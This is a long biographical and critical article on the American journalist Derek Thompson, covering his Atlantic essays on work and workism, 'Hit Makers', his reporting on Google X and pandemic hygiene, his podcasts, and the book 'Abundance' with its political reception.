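# Derek Thompson: career, books and public views of an American journalist

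## Northwestern, The Atlantic and the essays on work, 2008 to 2019

Derek Thompson (born 1986) is an American journalist who writes about economics, technology and work. He publishes a Substack newsletter under his own name, hosts *Plain English*, a news podcast on the Ringer network, and is a columnist for the online magazine The Argument. In June 2025 he left his full-time job as a staff writer at The Atlantic after almost 17 years at the magazine, where he remains a contributing writer. His best-known books are *Hit Makers* (2017), on why some cultural products become popular, and *Abundance* (2025), which he wrote with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein.

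Thompson studied journalism at Northwestern University and graduated in 2008. He also majored in legal studies and political science but has made little use of either, according to Berklee's *Derek Thompson* page. During his senior year he sent about 30 job applications to magazines, and every magazine turned him down. He then found a fellowship at The Atlantic, he told students on a return visit covered by the campus newspaper (Byrne, 2017, *Author, journalist Derek Thompson returns to NU to discuss new book*).

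Accounts differ on whether he began at the magazine in 2008 or 2009. In his farewell note of June 2025, *Why I'm Joining Substack*, he counted "almost 17 years," which puts his start in the second half of 2008. Other biographical summaries give 2009. Most likely, he arrived as a fellow in 2008 and became a regular writer the following year.

Early on, The Daily Beast introduced Thompson as "a blogger and staff editor at TheAtlantic.com." He later became the website's business editor, wrote a business column for the magazine and taught a class on writing for the internet at Columbia's journalism school, according to Roush (2025), in *Thompson departing The Atlantic*. He was a senior editor by 2017 and was still credited as one in December 2018, in WBUR's *Are Millennials Hurting The Economy, Or Vice Versa?* (2018). By February 2019 his byline read "staff writer."

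Thompson's web job began in the worst American labor market in decades. After the financial crisis of 2008, The Atlantic ran its online business section as a blog, where writers explained new statistics and economists' papers the same day. In a typical post from December 2009, *The Firing Crisis is Over. The Hiring Crisis Isn't*, Thompson discussed a survey showing that employers had hired fewer than 4 million people in a month, slightly down from the month before. He argued that layoffs had slowed, but people who had already lost their jobs still could not find new ones.

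In a longer post the following summer, *A Grand Unified Theory of the Jobless Recovery* (2010), Thompson explained why that might last. He drew on a paper by the Northwestern economist Robert J. Gordon to ask why companies had kept cutting jobs after profits returned in each of the last three downturns. Stock options had tied executives' pay to share prices, so executives protected quarterly profits by firing people. Weaker unions, imports, immigration and rising medical costs made layoffs easier or more attractive. Computers and outsourcing could replace mid-level office workers, and employers had learned to get by with part-timers and contractors who had no benefits. Thompson concluded that jobless recoveries "now appear to be the new normal." He treated technology as one of several causes in this post, but made it central to his argument five years later.

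He also got things wrong in this period, and he later revisited one of his mistakes. In 2012 he and his colleague Jordan Weissmann published "The Cheapest Generation," on why young adults were buying so few cars and houses. They suggested that millennials might simply not want them, according to MPR News' *Why aren't young people buying cars and houses?* (2012), but also listed stagnant wages and gas prices among the possible causes. In November 2018 three Federal Reserve economists, Christopher Kurz, Geng Li and Daniel Vine, tested whether millennials have different tastes. They found that important economic changes had influenced the generation's choices, according to a summary by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Thompson agreed with them the next month in "Millennials Didn't Kill the Economy. The Economy Killed Millennials."

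### "A World Without Work"

Thompson's first cover story for the magazine, in the July/August 2015 issue, opens in Youngstown, Ohio. For much of the twentieth century, steel mills gave the city one of the highest median incomes in the country. On September 19, 1977, Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced it would close its Campbell Works mill. Within five years the city lost 50,000 jobs and $1.3 billion in manufacturing wages. Thompson focused mostly on what happened to people afterward. Depression, domestic violence and suicide became more common, the caseload of the local mental-health center tripled within a decade, and the city built four prisons in the mid-1990s. He presented Youngstown as a preview of what a whole country might go through if work disappeared and nothing replaced it.

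Thompson used the "end of work" to mean a slow decline rather than mass unemployment, and he thought an unemployment rate of 30 or 50 percent within a decade very unlikely. He described technology gradually reducing wages and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with full-time jobs, until many Americans stopped expecting work to be a central part of adult life. The end point is usually called a post-work society, in which machines do so much that paid work is no longer the norm for adults. The idea was already familiar on the left. Jacobin's *Post-Work* (2013) described the goal as "fewer jobs and shorter hours" and traced it back through Bertrand Russell and Oscar Wilde. Thompson was asking what to do if such a society arrived, rather than advocating one as those writers did.

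Thompson acknowledged that people had been predicting the end of work for centuries and had always been wrong. He argued that the prediction should be taken seriously this time, first because labor's share of national output had fallen, with a pause in the 1990s, to its lowest level since the government started keeping track. He cited an estimate by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that roughly half of the fall came from businesses replacing workers with computers and software. He also noted that about one in six men aged 25 to 54 had no job, a share that had been rising since the 1970s.

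The rest of the case was about what software might soon do. The four most common American occupations were retail salesperson, cashier, food server and office clerk. Together they employed 15.4 million people, nearly a tenth of the labor force, and Oxford researchers had rated all four as highly susceptible to automation. New industries seemed unlikely to absorb so many people. In 1964 AT&T, the most valuable company in America, had about 759,000 employees. Google in 2015 was worth considerably more, after adjusting for inflation, but had about 55,000.

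This evidence is uneven. The figures on wages and on men without jobs describe things that had happened, but technology was only one of the causes. The Oxford ratings do concern technology, but they are judgments about what machines could do, not about what employers will pay for. Youngstown is evidence about what joblessness does to a city, not about whether technology causes it, since foreign competition and aging plants had much more to do with the mill's closing than automation did.

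Thompson then described three ways people without jobs might live, which he called consumption, communal creativity and contingency. In the first, people spend their free time on leisure. He was doubtful about this, because surveys of how Americans use their time showed that men without jobs spent much of it watching television and sleeping. For the second, he visited the Columbus Idea Foundry, a large shared workshop in Ohio where members make things for pleasure and sometimes for sale. For the third, he returned to Youngstown, where people pieced together an income from part-time and informal jobs. He expected some mixture of all three. He also discussed what government could do, including taxing the owners of capital to pay for a basic income. But he suspected that a check alone would not give people enough to do, and he leaned toward paying them for some kind of activity.

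Thompson called the signs so far "murky and suggestive." He noted that the deepest job cuts usually come in recessions, so the evidence would be clearer after the next couple of downturns. He claimed only that the possibility was serious enough to start planning for.

Mike Konczal, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a liberal think tank, replied within days in the institute's *The Hard Work of Taking Apart Post-Work Fantasy* (2015). He called the essay probably the best of its kind and hoped it would be the last. He thought the scenario unlikely, and argued that a magazine writer in the 1850s could have correctly predicted the collapse of farm employment and then wrongly concluded that work would end. He also complained that Thompson treated globalization and technology as the same thing, and argued that weak wages in recent decades, which had as much to do with institutions as with machines,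 proved nothing about the long run.

But most of Konczal's reply is about politics. He argued that if people think automation is coming anyway, organizing workers or pushing for full employment seems to have little point. He said he already saw this attitude among liberal groups. To show how much work would remain, he supposed that total hours worked in the United States began falling immediately by 4 percent a year, reaching about a quarter of their starting level after 34 years. Americans would still work around 2 billion work-years over that period, and the conditions of that work would matter a great deal. He added that cheap labor gives companies little reason to automate, so anyone who wants a post-work future should first want workers to have more bargaining power.

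Konczal also pointed out that total work can shrink because some people stop working altogether or because everyone works somewhat less. These would be very different societies, but end-of-work articles tend to ignore the choice between them. They also ignore who owns the machines. If machines produce most of the income, their owners will be extremely rich, and Konczal saw no reason to expect them to share. He thought that people without jobs might as easily end up as refugees as artisans. The objection about ownership seems the most damaging. Thompson did propose taxing capital, but he wrote much more about how people would fill their days than about why the owners would agree to pay.

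American employment since 2015 has mostly supported Konczal's view. The recession that Thompson was waiting for came with the pandemic in 2020, but a jobless recovery did not follow. The MIT labor economist David Autor (2024) wrote that four years after the pandemic began, unemployment was back to its pre-pandemic low and the industrialized world was "awash in jobs." The chief economist of the payroll company ADP told Fortune (2024) that "there's never been more people working in America." Neither statement fully settles the matter, because a growing population raises the number of workers, and the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job, the group that worried Thompson. The share of 25-to-54-year-olds with a job is a fairer test. By official figures, it was about 77 percent in mid-2015 and close to 81 percent in 2024, around its highest since 2001.

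So the decline Thompson hoped to explain had partly reversed, which suggests that much of it reflected the slow recovery from 2008. In his newsletter Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias recalls that the automation theory was prominent in those years and that President Obama was among those who voiced it. Yglesias says he thought it was wrong at the time. By 2024, the software of 2015 had not had the effect Thompson described, though later technology still could. Thompson reopened the question in 2025 with new evidence on AI and young workers.

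### Workism and *On Work*

After worrying in the 2015 essay about people who would have too little work, Thompson wrote about people who could afford to work less but didn't in *Workism Is Making Americans Miserable* (2019). He began with the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people in the twenty-first century would work 15 hours a week. Average hours did fall for Americans, but Thompson argued that work had become a kind of religion for the college-educated elite. He called this workism, which he defined as the belief that work is "the centerpiece of one's identity and life's purpose" and that any policy to promote human welfare must encourage more work.

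The evidence is mainly about working hours. Between 1950 and 2012, the average American employee's working year became only 10 percent shorter, while those of Dutch and German employees shrank by about 40 percent. In 1980, the highest-earning American men worked fewer hours a week than middle-class and poor men, according to a survey that Thompson attributed to the Minneapolis Fed. By 2005, the richest tenth of married men had the longest average workweek. This is odd, because the rich have usually bought leisure.

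Thompson considered whether elite workers put in long hours to compete for status and income. He preferred an explanation closer to faith, in which they go to the office because they feel most themselves there. Data on hours can't be used to tell which explanation is right, since a lawyer who stays until ten to make partner works the same hours as one who stays out of love for the job. He also cited a Pew survey in which 95 percent of teenagers rated enjoyable work as extremely or very important for their adult lives, against 47 percent for getting married. This gives his explanation some support, though wanting to enjoy a job is very different from worshipping it.

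The second half of his definition, on policy, was better supported. Whatever Americans believe about work, most of those with health insurance get it through an employer, the country guarantees no paid parental leave, and the 1996 welfare law made many benefits depend on having a job.

Thompson argued that few jobs can supply meaning and community, so a culture that tells everyone to look for them at work will leave most people feeling that they have failed. He cited a Gallup figure that 87 percent of employees are not engaged at their jobs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure matches Gallup's worldwide estimate, while the company's American surveys from those years show about a third of workers engaged. Thompson admitted that he was a workist himself and that writer's block could send him into "an existential funk." He proposed a basic income, parental leave, subsidized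 child care and a child allowance, but conceded that these might do little for the rich, who were the most devoted to work.

The essay supplies an explanation missing from the earlier one. If Americans get their identity and health insurance from their jobs, they lose much more than a wage when they lose work, which makes Youngstown's collapse easier to understand. The essay also bears on Konczal's question about how work would shrink. The people best placed to cut their hours had spent decades adding to them, so there was little reason to think a richer economy would spread the remaining work evenly on its own.

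High earners' hours have since fallen. The top-earning tenth of American men worked 77 fewer hours in 2022 than the same group had in 2019, according to The Wall Street Journal's *High-Earning Men Are Cutting Back on Their Working Hours* (2023). That is a drop of 3 percent, or about an hour and a half a week, which implies that these men still worked roughly 48 hours a week. Thompson wrote about the change in *America's Fever of Workaholism Is Finally Breaking*, in January 2023, saying that the rich were buying more free time for the first time in 50 years.

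*On Work* (2023), a 112-page paperback in a series that The Atlantic draws from its archive, brings together both lines of thought. It collects six of Thompson's essays, four of them from before the pandemic. According to Penguin Random House, their topics range from mass automation to workism, remote work and AI. In *Derek Thompson on Working*, an interview about the book, Hickey (2023) asked him how workism differs from similar ideas. Thompson answered that careerism is an interest in moving up within a company, and workaholism is spending too much time on work. Workism is broader, because a whole society can be workist.

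One chapter is in tension with the 2015 cover story. It describes research showing that housewives worked about 51 hours a week in 1920 and 53 in the 1960s, despite the arrival of refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines. Standards of cleanliness rose, so the time the machines saved went into more housework. Thompson told Hickey that ChatGPT might have the same effect on academics, who could respond to faster research by writing more papers. But he accepted that AI might prove better than people at much office work. In that case, he guessed, new jobs would come from managing the AI and from luxury services, where customers pay for a person they don't strictly need.

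## Hit Makers, pandemic reporting and the podcasts, 2017 to 2021

Between his essays on automation and workism, Thompson wrote *Hit Makers* (2017), a book about why some songs, films, paintings and household goods become popular. In an interview with his publisher, Penguin Random House, he summarized its thesis as "familiarity beats originality and distribution beats content." The first half deals with what people like, and the second with how it reaches them.

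### Familiarity

Thompson writes in *Hit Makers* that most consumers are curious about new things but afraid of anything too new. He takes his rule for addressing both feelings from Raymond Loewy, a French-born industrial designer whose firm designed the Greyhound bus and the Lucky Strike pack. Loewy called it MAYA, for "most advanced yet acceptable." Thompson also passed on Loewy's advice to sellers in *The Four-Letter Code To Selling Just About Anything* (2017), a magazine article published just before the book. Loewy advised them to make surprising products feel familiar and familiar products somewhat surprising.

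People tend to like a thing more after they have seen or heard it several times, probably because the mind takes it in more easily. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. In a TEDx talk, *The four-letter code to selling anything*, Thompson gave the example that people prefer their face in a mirror to their face in a photograph because they see the mirror image every day. He also described Discover Weekly, a Spotify playlist meant to introduce listeners to new music, which people used less when familiar songs disappeared from it.

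The exposure research is solid, but MAYA is much harder to test. Almost any hit looks both new and familiar in hindsight, and so do many flops. The sales figures are also weak evidence. Sears's annual refrigerator sales rose from 60,000 to 275,000 within two years of Loewy's redesign, according to a passage quoted in Porchlight Books' review of *Hit Makers*, but American households were buying more refrigerators from every manufacturer in the mid-1930s.

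### Distribution

Thompson's main example of distribution is the French painter Gustave Caillebotte, who was rich enough to buy his friends' pictures when few people wanted them. When he died in 1894, he left close to 70 of them to the French state. After long negotiations, the state accepted a little over half. They went on view in 1897 at the Musée du Luxembourg in Paris, the first display of Impressionism in a French national museum. The pictures were by Cézanne, Degas, Manet, Monet, Pissarro, Renoir and Sisley, who are still the painters most people associate with the movement. Caillebotte left his own work out of the gift, and for decades few people knew him as a painter.

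Thompson argues that the museum show brought these seven painters attention, that this led books to reproduce their work, and that the reproductions made later viewers like them more. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested the last step. He counted how often Impressionist paintings appeared in the university library's books, then showed students pairs of similar pictures, one reproduced often and the other rarely. They preferred the more common one about six times in ten. In another class he repeatedly showed the obscure pictures during lectures, without comment, and by the end of the course the preference for the famous ones had disappeared.

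This is good evidence that exposure affects taste, though six in ten is a modest preference. It is weaker evidence that the bequest created the canon. Caillebotte may have been good at choosing paintings, and the dealer Paul Durand-Ruel had been selling many of the same painters in Paris and New York for years. The bequest probably strengthened reputations that were already growing.

In the book's best-known argument, Thompson applies the same idea to the internet. He concludes that most apparently viral hits are really broadcasts, in which one source reaches a huge audience at once. People usually say something "went viral" to mean that it spread like a disease, with each person passing it on to a few others over many generations. Thompson cites a 2012 study in which Yahoo researchers traced millions of messages on Twitter. More than 90 percent of the messages didn't spread at all, and only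 about 1 percent were shared more than seven times. Around 95 percent of what people saw came directly from the original source or from someone one step away. He gave the publisher the example of an article on Reddit's front page. Millions of people have seen it there, but a reader who gets it from a friend may think it has gone viral.

Figures on typical messages are a poor guide to the rare ones that become hits. Some of the same researchers addressed this in a larger study, published before the book, of about a billion cascades on Twitter. They found that popular posts spread in both ways and in nearly every combination of the two, but that the size of the largest single broadcast mostly determined how popular a post became. This supports Thompson's emphasis on broadcasts, but not the claim in the contents list on Apple Books' *Hit Makers* page that data scientists "proved that 'going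 viral' is a myth."

The Washington Free Beacon's review of *Hit Makers* (2017), "Going Viral," found the thesis strong but complained that the book tends to ignore how opinions spread by conversation before the internet. The objection is fair, because Twitter data can't show what people told each other at work. But Thompson also writes that "the broadcasts come first, but they are not enough," and that the biggest hits are those that people can't stop discussing. He gives the example of Brahms's lullaby, which became famous around the world because German emigrants took it with them in the nineteenth century, as the Bob on Books review recounts. This example helps answer the reviewer, but it weakens Thompson's general claim that broadcasts come first, because the lullaby spread through parents singing to their children.

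Thompson overstated the case for distribution in the publisher's interview. He said that if one of two equally catchy songs gets radio play and the other goes on Spotify without promotion, the one on the radio "always, always, always wins." Two years later, "Old Town Road" by Lil Nas X spread through short videos on TikTok and entered the American singles chart with very little radio play. TikTok is also a distributor, but its software shows a post to more strangers when the first ones respond well, so distribution and content are harder to separate there than they were on the radio.

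A reviewer in Nassau Weekly, a Princeton student paper, thought *Hit Makers* showed that the "science of popularity" in its subtitle was impossible. Thompson largely agreed. He compared cultural markets to the weather, which people can explain but can't forecast two weeks ahead, and said that anyone offering a formula for hits would be lying. The paperback nevertheless had the subtitle *How to Succeed in an Age of Distraction*. The book won the American Marketing Association's Leonard L. Berry Marketing Book Award for 2018.

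### Inside X

Thompson's second cover story for The Atlantic, *Google X and the Science of Radical Creativity* (2017), was about where new technology comes from. X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, rarely admits journalists, but Thompson spent several days there and talked to more than a dozen of its staff.

Every project at X has to address a huge problem, offer a radical solution and use reasonably feasible technology. The Rapid Evaluation team considers more than 100 ideas a year and tries to reject most of them quickly. Thompson pitched the team on building houses on the ocean to relieve the housing shortage in coastal cities. Its members asked what more housing would achieve and whether the real problem was the cost of transportation, and nobody mentioned oceans or floating. Thompson took this as a lesson in finding the right question first.

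Project Loon began in a similar way. Rich DeVaul, the team's leader, wanted to bring the internet to the roughly 4 billion people without a fast connection, and first proposed a cheap solar-powered tablet. His colleagues told him that access was a bigger problem than hardware. Cables and towers cost too much in mountains and jungles, and satellites were also too expensive. DeVaul then suggested balloons floating 13 miles up, which steered by rising or sinking until they reached a wind blowing the right way. By the time Thompson visited, they were providing internet service outside Lima.

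X also paid people to end their own failing projects. A team called Foghorn had learned to make fuel from seawater, but after oil prices collapsed in 2015, its members calculated that they couldn't compete with gasoline soon enough. They recommended closing the project, and X gave the whole team a bonus. Astro Teller, who runs X, told Thompson that this was cheaper than letting doomed projects go on for years.

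Thompson used the visit to argue more broadly about invention and innovation. Bell Labs invented the transistor in the 1940s, and Texas Instruments innovated in the 1950s by putting it into a radio that people could buy. He argued that competition helps innovation, but that invention has usually needed a laboratory that doesn't have to make a profit. AT&T's legal monopoly supported Bell Labs. Xerox's PARC laboratory developed much of the modern personal computer, but Xerox failed to profit from most of it. Thompson thought the United States had plenty of innovation and too little invention, and he blamed both the government and companies. Research and development had fallen from nearly 12 percent of the federal budget in the 1960s to 4 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the Apollo program ran during the 1960s, but the decline is real. He returned to the subject in his later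 work on the abundance agenda.

He was less sure that X itself was the answer. Critics in Silicon Valley told him it had spent a great deal without producing a blockbuster. He asked Teller whether X would have backed a plan in 2003 to put college yearbooks online, the idea behind Facebook, and Teller said X would probably have turned it down. Some of the most valuable companies started with small ideas that X would have rejected as too easy.

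X's record since then is mixed. Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021 because it couldn't find a way to make it profitable, and SpaceX has since sold internet access from satellites, the option X had ruled out as too expensive. Waymo, the self-driving car company that started at X, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Bringing Moonshots to Market* (2026), Teller says that X evaluates hundreds of ideas a year and hopes for a few great successes each decade, naming Waymo, the AI group Google Brain and Wing's delivery drones. He also announced a partnership with an independent venture firm to fund some projects as startups outside Alphabet. Other investors now share the cost, which partly answers Thompson's question about how long Alphabet would keep supporting X if it didn't produce another Google.

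### Hygiene theater

In July 2020, when American businesses were advertising how thoroughly they cleaned, Thompson wrote "Hygiene Theater Is a Huge Waste of Time," which Route Fifty (2020) reprinted. He argued that the coronavirus spread mainly through the air and rarely from surfaces, and that most of the scrubbing therefore made people feel safer without protecting them. He adapted the name from "security theater," a term his colleague James Fallows had often used for airport searches after September 11.

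The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had said in May that touching surfaces was not thought to be the main way the virus spread. Earlier laboratory studies had alarmed people by finding the virus on surfaces after hours or days. Emanuel Goldman, a microbiologist at Rutgers, argued in a Lancet journal that those studies had used unrealistic amounts of virus. He told Thompson that as many as 100 people might have to sneeze on the same spot to leave as much virus as some of the studies used.

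Thompson's best evidence against surface transmission came from a building in Seoul. About half the workers on one side of an 11th-floor call center fell ill, but less than 1 percent of the other people in the building did, though more than 1,000 of them shared elevators and pressed the same buttons. The evidence was reasonable, but it couldn't rule out surface transmission, because people who breathed the same air inside the call center also touched the same things.

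In the article, Thompson also worried about what the cleaning displaced. New York's transit authority was on course to spend more than $100 million that year on cleaning and disinfectants while considering service cuts, and it closed the subway every night to clean. He worried more that clean tables would persuade people to eat in badly ventilated rooms. He wanted the government to close bars, gyms and indoor restaurants and pay them to stay closed. He repeated his sources' advice that people should still wash their hands and accepted deep cleaning in hospitals.

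The main claim has held up well. Thompson repeated it in a follow-up in February 2021, which Gruber (2021) quoted on the technology blog Daring Fireball. Two months later the CDC estimated that a single contact with a contaminated surface had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an infection. The New York subway went back to running all night that May.

Later research gave some support to the advice about hands. In 2023, researchers at Imperial College London reported that in London households with a COVID-19 case, people were more likely to catch the virus if the infected person had it on their hands. But a shared home is very different from a subway train, and the finding doesn't justify disinfecting trains every night. Thompson was a little early in writing that scientists had "converged" on the air as the route. They still disagreed about how far small airborne particles could carry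 the infection, and health agencies didn't fully acknowledge the role of these particles until 2021.

### The podcasts

Thompson's first podcast, *Crazy/Genius*, began at The Atlantic in 2018 and covered technology, science and culture in short seasons. It was nominated at the iHeartMedia podcast awards in its first year. In May 2019, as the third season was starting, Thompson talked to Hickey (2019) in *Numlock Sunday* about why privacy is a fairly recent idea. Some guests came from places he had reported on. In *Its Peanut Butter Genie Time*, published by the laboratory X, a staff member recalls going on the show to discuss AI as a "powerful but painfully literal genie" that people could use to invent things faster.

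*Plain English* started on November 16, 2021, at The Ringer, a sports and culture company owned by Spotify. It was more of a news program, in which Thompson and an expert guest discussed the week's headlines every Tuesday and Friday, according to *Introducing Plain English with Derek Thompson* (2021). In an early episode, *The Four Biggest Myths of the U.S. Economy* (2021), the investor and author Morgan Housel joined him to argue about inflation, robots and people quitting their jobs. Thompson also gave a 100-second summary of the Omicron variant.

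The show still comes out twice a week, but it has become longer and less tied to the headlines. Play Podcasts counted 375 episodes by May 2026, with a median length of 52 minutes. Of the 11 episodes released between October 6 and November 10, 2026, nine ran for more than an hour, according to Thompson's show notes (2026). Three were about the midterm elections and three were mainly about AI, while others covered topics such as Netflix, friendship and a suspected case of plague in Siberia. Most guests study or report on a subject, such as the New York Times political analyst Nate Cohn and the physician Ashish Jha, but a Democratic congressman, Josh Harder, also appeared. The show now has a YouTube channel, and Thompson has recorded it before a live audience in Washington.

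Thompson called himself "an inveterate dilettante" when explaining how he picks subjects in a 2024 interview on Longform, a podcast about nonfiction writing (*Episode 572*). He said he likes solving mysteries, and after he has solved two or three in one field, it starts to seem less mysterious and he moves on. He compared the job to having a flashlight he can point into any dark corner.

That description fits the range of his work in these years, from Impressionism to subway cleaning. It also fits a book he planned about cultlike followings in media, entertainment and marketing, which he told his listeners he never wrote. But he has been more persistent than the description suggests. He has written about the future of work since 2015, and he kept thinking for years about the question he took to X, why the country had become worse at inventing things.

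## The abundance agenda, the book and "The Anti-Social Century", 2022 to 2025

In January 2022, The Atlantic published Thompson's *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems*, an essay about why America kept running out of things it needed. He had started it a few days before Christmas 2021, after shivering in a long line outside a Washington library for a rapid COVID test. The pandemic was nearly two years old and the Omicron variant was spreading, but tests were still scarce.

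Thompson blamed the shortage on policy. The Food and Drug Administration had been slow to approve rapid tests, and the Biden administration didn't announce bulk orders until Omicron had arrived. Britain and Canada had given out millions of tests for free. He saw the same pattern in medicine, housing and transit. The United States had fewer doctors per person than almost any other rich country, partly because it limited hospital training places. Regulations stopped developers from putting up taller apartment buildings in the most expensive cities. New York opened 28 subway stations between 1900 and 1904, but a century later it took about 17 years to open three on Second Avenue.

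Thompson called for an "abundance agenda" that would increase the supply of essential goods. Liberals tend to respond to high prices by helping people pay, and conservatives by cutting taxes and spending, but neither helps much if supply can't grow. In housing, for example, buyers with more money will bid up the price of the same number of homes. His agenda combined the left's concern for human welfare, libertarians' habit of looking for harmful regulations, and the right's interest in national greatness, by which he meant things like safe public spaces, good government services and widely shared wealth.

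Thompson wanted the government to pay for more medical residencies and make it easier for foreign doctors to practice. He said states and cities could ban single-family zoning, as California had, or have almost no zoning, like Houston. He also called for more skilled immigration, more nuclear, solar and wind plants, and a program to build vaccine factories around the world, like Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that sped COVID vaccines into production in 2020.

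The subway comparison is one of the essay's weaker parts because it leaves out that workers dug much of the 1904 line by tearing up the street, which New Yorkers would hardly accept today. The essay also offers little on college, where Thompson conceded that close, personal teaching is hard to expand.

Ezra Klein had been moving toward the same idea, and in September 2021 he published a New York Times essay calling for "supply-side progressivism." He explained its origins to Thompson in a podcast episode, *Derek Thompson and Ezra Klein on the Essay That Inspired Their New Book* (2025). Klein thought anger at social media billionaires had turned the left against technology in general. He admired the YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard"), who campaign for more housing, and thought clean energy needed a similar movement. He had also moved back to California, which had failed to build enough homes, transit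 or clean power.

Thompson had just returned from leave, during which he had struggled to write a history of American technological progress. One of its themes was the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. "Ideas are cheap; building is hard," he told Klein. In his 2017 article on the X laboratory, he had worried more about a lack of invention. After the January essay came out, Klein texted him, "Maybe we should write this book together?" Thompson agreed within a minute.

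### *Abundance*

Klein and Thompson published *Abundance* in March 2025. It opens in 2050, in a country with clean energy, plentiful housing and advanced technology, and works backward to the politics that might produce it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Poverty of Progressive Abundance* (2025). In the opening scene, AI has made workers so productive that most people finish what used to be a week's work in a few days, for the same pay. AI's profits are shared, on the grounds that it learned from humanity's collective knowledge. Thompson had imagined shorter hours in his 2015 essay on the end of work, and Mike Konczal asked at the time why the owners of the machines would share the income. The opening scene credits labor rights and economic reforms but doesn't explain how anyone won them.

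Most of the book is about the present. MPR News' *Derek Thompson and Ezra Klein's new book looks at 'failed liberal policies'* (2025) quotes its claim that America's story in this century is one of "chosen scarcities." In the 1960s and 1970s, governments were running highways through neighborhoods and companies were polluting rivers. Liberals responded with laws that required environmental studies and let citizens sue. These laws did a lot of good, but people could also use them to delay an apartment building or a solar farm. In a passage that Commonweal quotes, Thompson and Klein complain that laws meant to protect nature now block clean-energy projects.

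*Abundance* uses an example from San Francisco to show how reasonable government rules can cause problems in combination. The city's publicly funded apartments for homeless people typically took about six years to build and cost more than $600,000 each. Tahanan, a building with 145 small apartments, took about three years and cost less than $400,000 per apartment. Its developers used private money for construction, so they avoided many of the city's requirements, including rules that favor small local contractors. Most liberals would support the purpose of each requirement, but together the requirements leave the city with fewer homes for homeless people.

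The authors aim this criticism mainly at their own side. In a passage Reason quoted, they describe Californians who put up lawn signs welcoming everyone but live in neighborhoods where residents organize against new homes. In Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals*, Thompson said the project became more self-critical as he reported it. He said Democrats should be able to promise to make America like California, but Republicans use the same words as a threat.

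Klein and Thompson also give an example of a government moving quickly. In 2023 a gasoline tanker caught fire under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and part of the highway collapsed. Prospect's *Economic growth and the search for abundance* (2025) recounts that Governor Josh Shapiro waived the usual rules for public works, and union crews working around the clock had traffic moving again in 12 days. This shows that procedure takes time, but it is weaker evidence about new projects, because the road already existed and almost nobody wanted it to stay closed.

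### Invention and deployment

Thompson's reporting matters most in the later chapters, on how science produces new ideas and how those ideas reach people. Experts told him that the federal government funds too little risky scientific research. The book's main example is Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist who came to the United States in 1985 and later worked at the University of Pennsylvania.

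Karikó studied messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. She thought doctors could give patients artificial mRNA so that their own cells would make a medicine. But artificial mRNA triggered an immune reaction that caused inflammation, and few scientists expected the idea to work. Reviewers repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her. She later met the immunologist Drew Weissman at a photocopier, and they began working together. In 2005 they reported that replacing one of mRNA's four building blocks with a slightly different one kept the immune system from overreacting. Moderna and BioNTech both used modified mRNA in their COVID vaccines, and Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

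Klein and Thompson use her name for the general problem that American science funding favors established researchers and safe ideas. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, relies on panels of scientists to judge proposals. When money is short, a panel can easily reject an unusual project for lack of evidence, even though the applicant needs a grant to collect that evidence. Applying also takes time. In surveys, researchers have said they spend more than 40 percent of their time on federally funded projects doing administrative work.

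One career can't show how often this happens. Most proposals that reviewers think unpromising probably are, and books rarely cover them. The story also helps the NIH's critics less than it first appears to, because Weissman's NIH grants supported the work behind the 2005 discovery.

A study by the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues is better evidence. They compared scientists funded by the NIH with similarly accomplished ones funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that backs people for several years and tolerates early failure. The Hughes scientists produced many more highly cited papers and also more flops, as expected if they were taking bigger risks. But the institute is good at choosing scientists and gives them generous budgets, so the freedom may not explain the whole difference. Klein and Thompson want the government to settle such questions by trying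 several ways of awarding grants and comparing the results.

*Abundance* argues that Americans give too much credit to the moment of discovery and too little to the long period of improvement that turns a discovery into something people can use. Solar power is one example. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but the United States cut its support for solar power in the 1980s. Germany later paid people to install panels, China built the factories, and prices fell as manufacturers gained experience.

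Operation Warp Speed is their best example of the government doing this second job. Companies usually wait for trial results before building a factory, because a failed vaccine would make the factory worthless. In 2020 the government took on that risk. It funded several vaccines based on different technologies, paid for manufacturing while trials were still running, and promised to buy doses if the vaccines worked. Moderna received both development money and orders. Pfizer, BioNTech's partner, refused development money but accepted an order for 100 million doses, worth almost $2 billion. Officials also looked for smaller obstacles and paid the glassmaker Corning to produce more vials. Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

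Nobody can know how long the vaccines would have taken without the program, and Pfizer might have moved almost as fast. The program also had advantages that an apartment project lacks. Its goal was easy to define, the government was the main buyer, and the emergency overrode most opposition. Still, the program did what *Abundance* recommends. It found out what was holding up a particular technology and paid to remove it. If the government had paid only for research, a lack of factories and vials would have delayed the use of Karikó's discovery.

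### Sales and political influence

*Abundance* reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that it had sold 138,909 hardcover copies in the United States by early July 2025. Barack Obama named it one of his favorite books of the year, according to the publisher's text on Libby.

The clearest sign of political influence came that June, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California mentioned the book as he signed two bills that exempted many new homes in built-up areas from the state's environmental review law. In October he signed another law that allows taller apartment buildings near major transit stops. California's YIMBY legislators had been pushing for similar measures for years before the book came out, but it gave Newsom a popular way to describe them. In Congress, Representative Josh Harder founded the bipartisan Build America Caucus.

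The word "abundance" became divisive. Bendavid (2025) reported in The Washington Post that when Democrats gathered to discuss the idea, left-wing critics called the event "Abundance Coachella," after the music festival. In *The A-word*, Weigel (2025) reported that the movement's leaders used its largest conference, in September 2025, to discuss why so many people in politics treated the movement's name as a dirty word. A year later, in *Is 'abundance' really dead?*, Weigel (2026) found that progressives had strongly resisted the ideas but that some Democrats were still taking them up.

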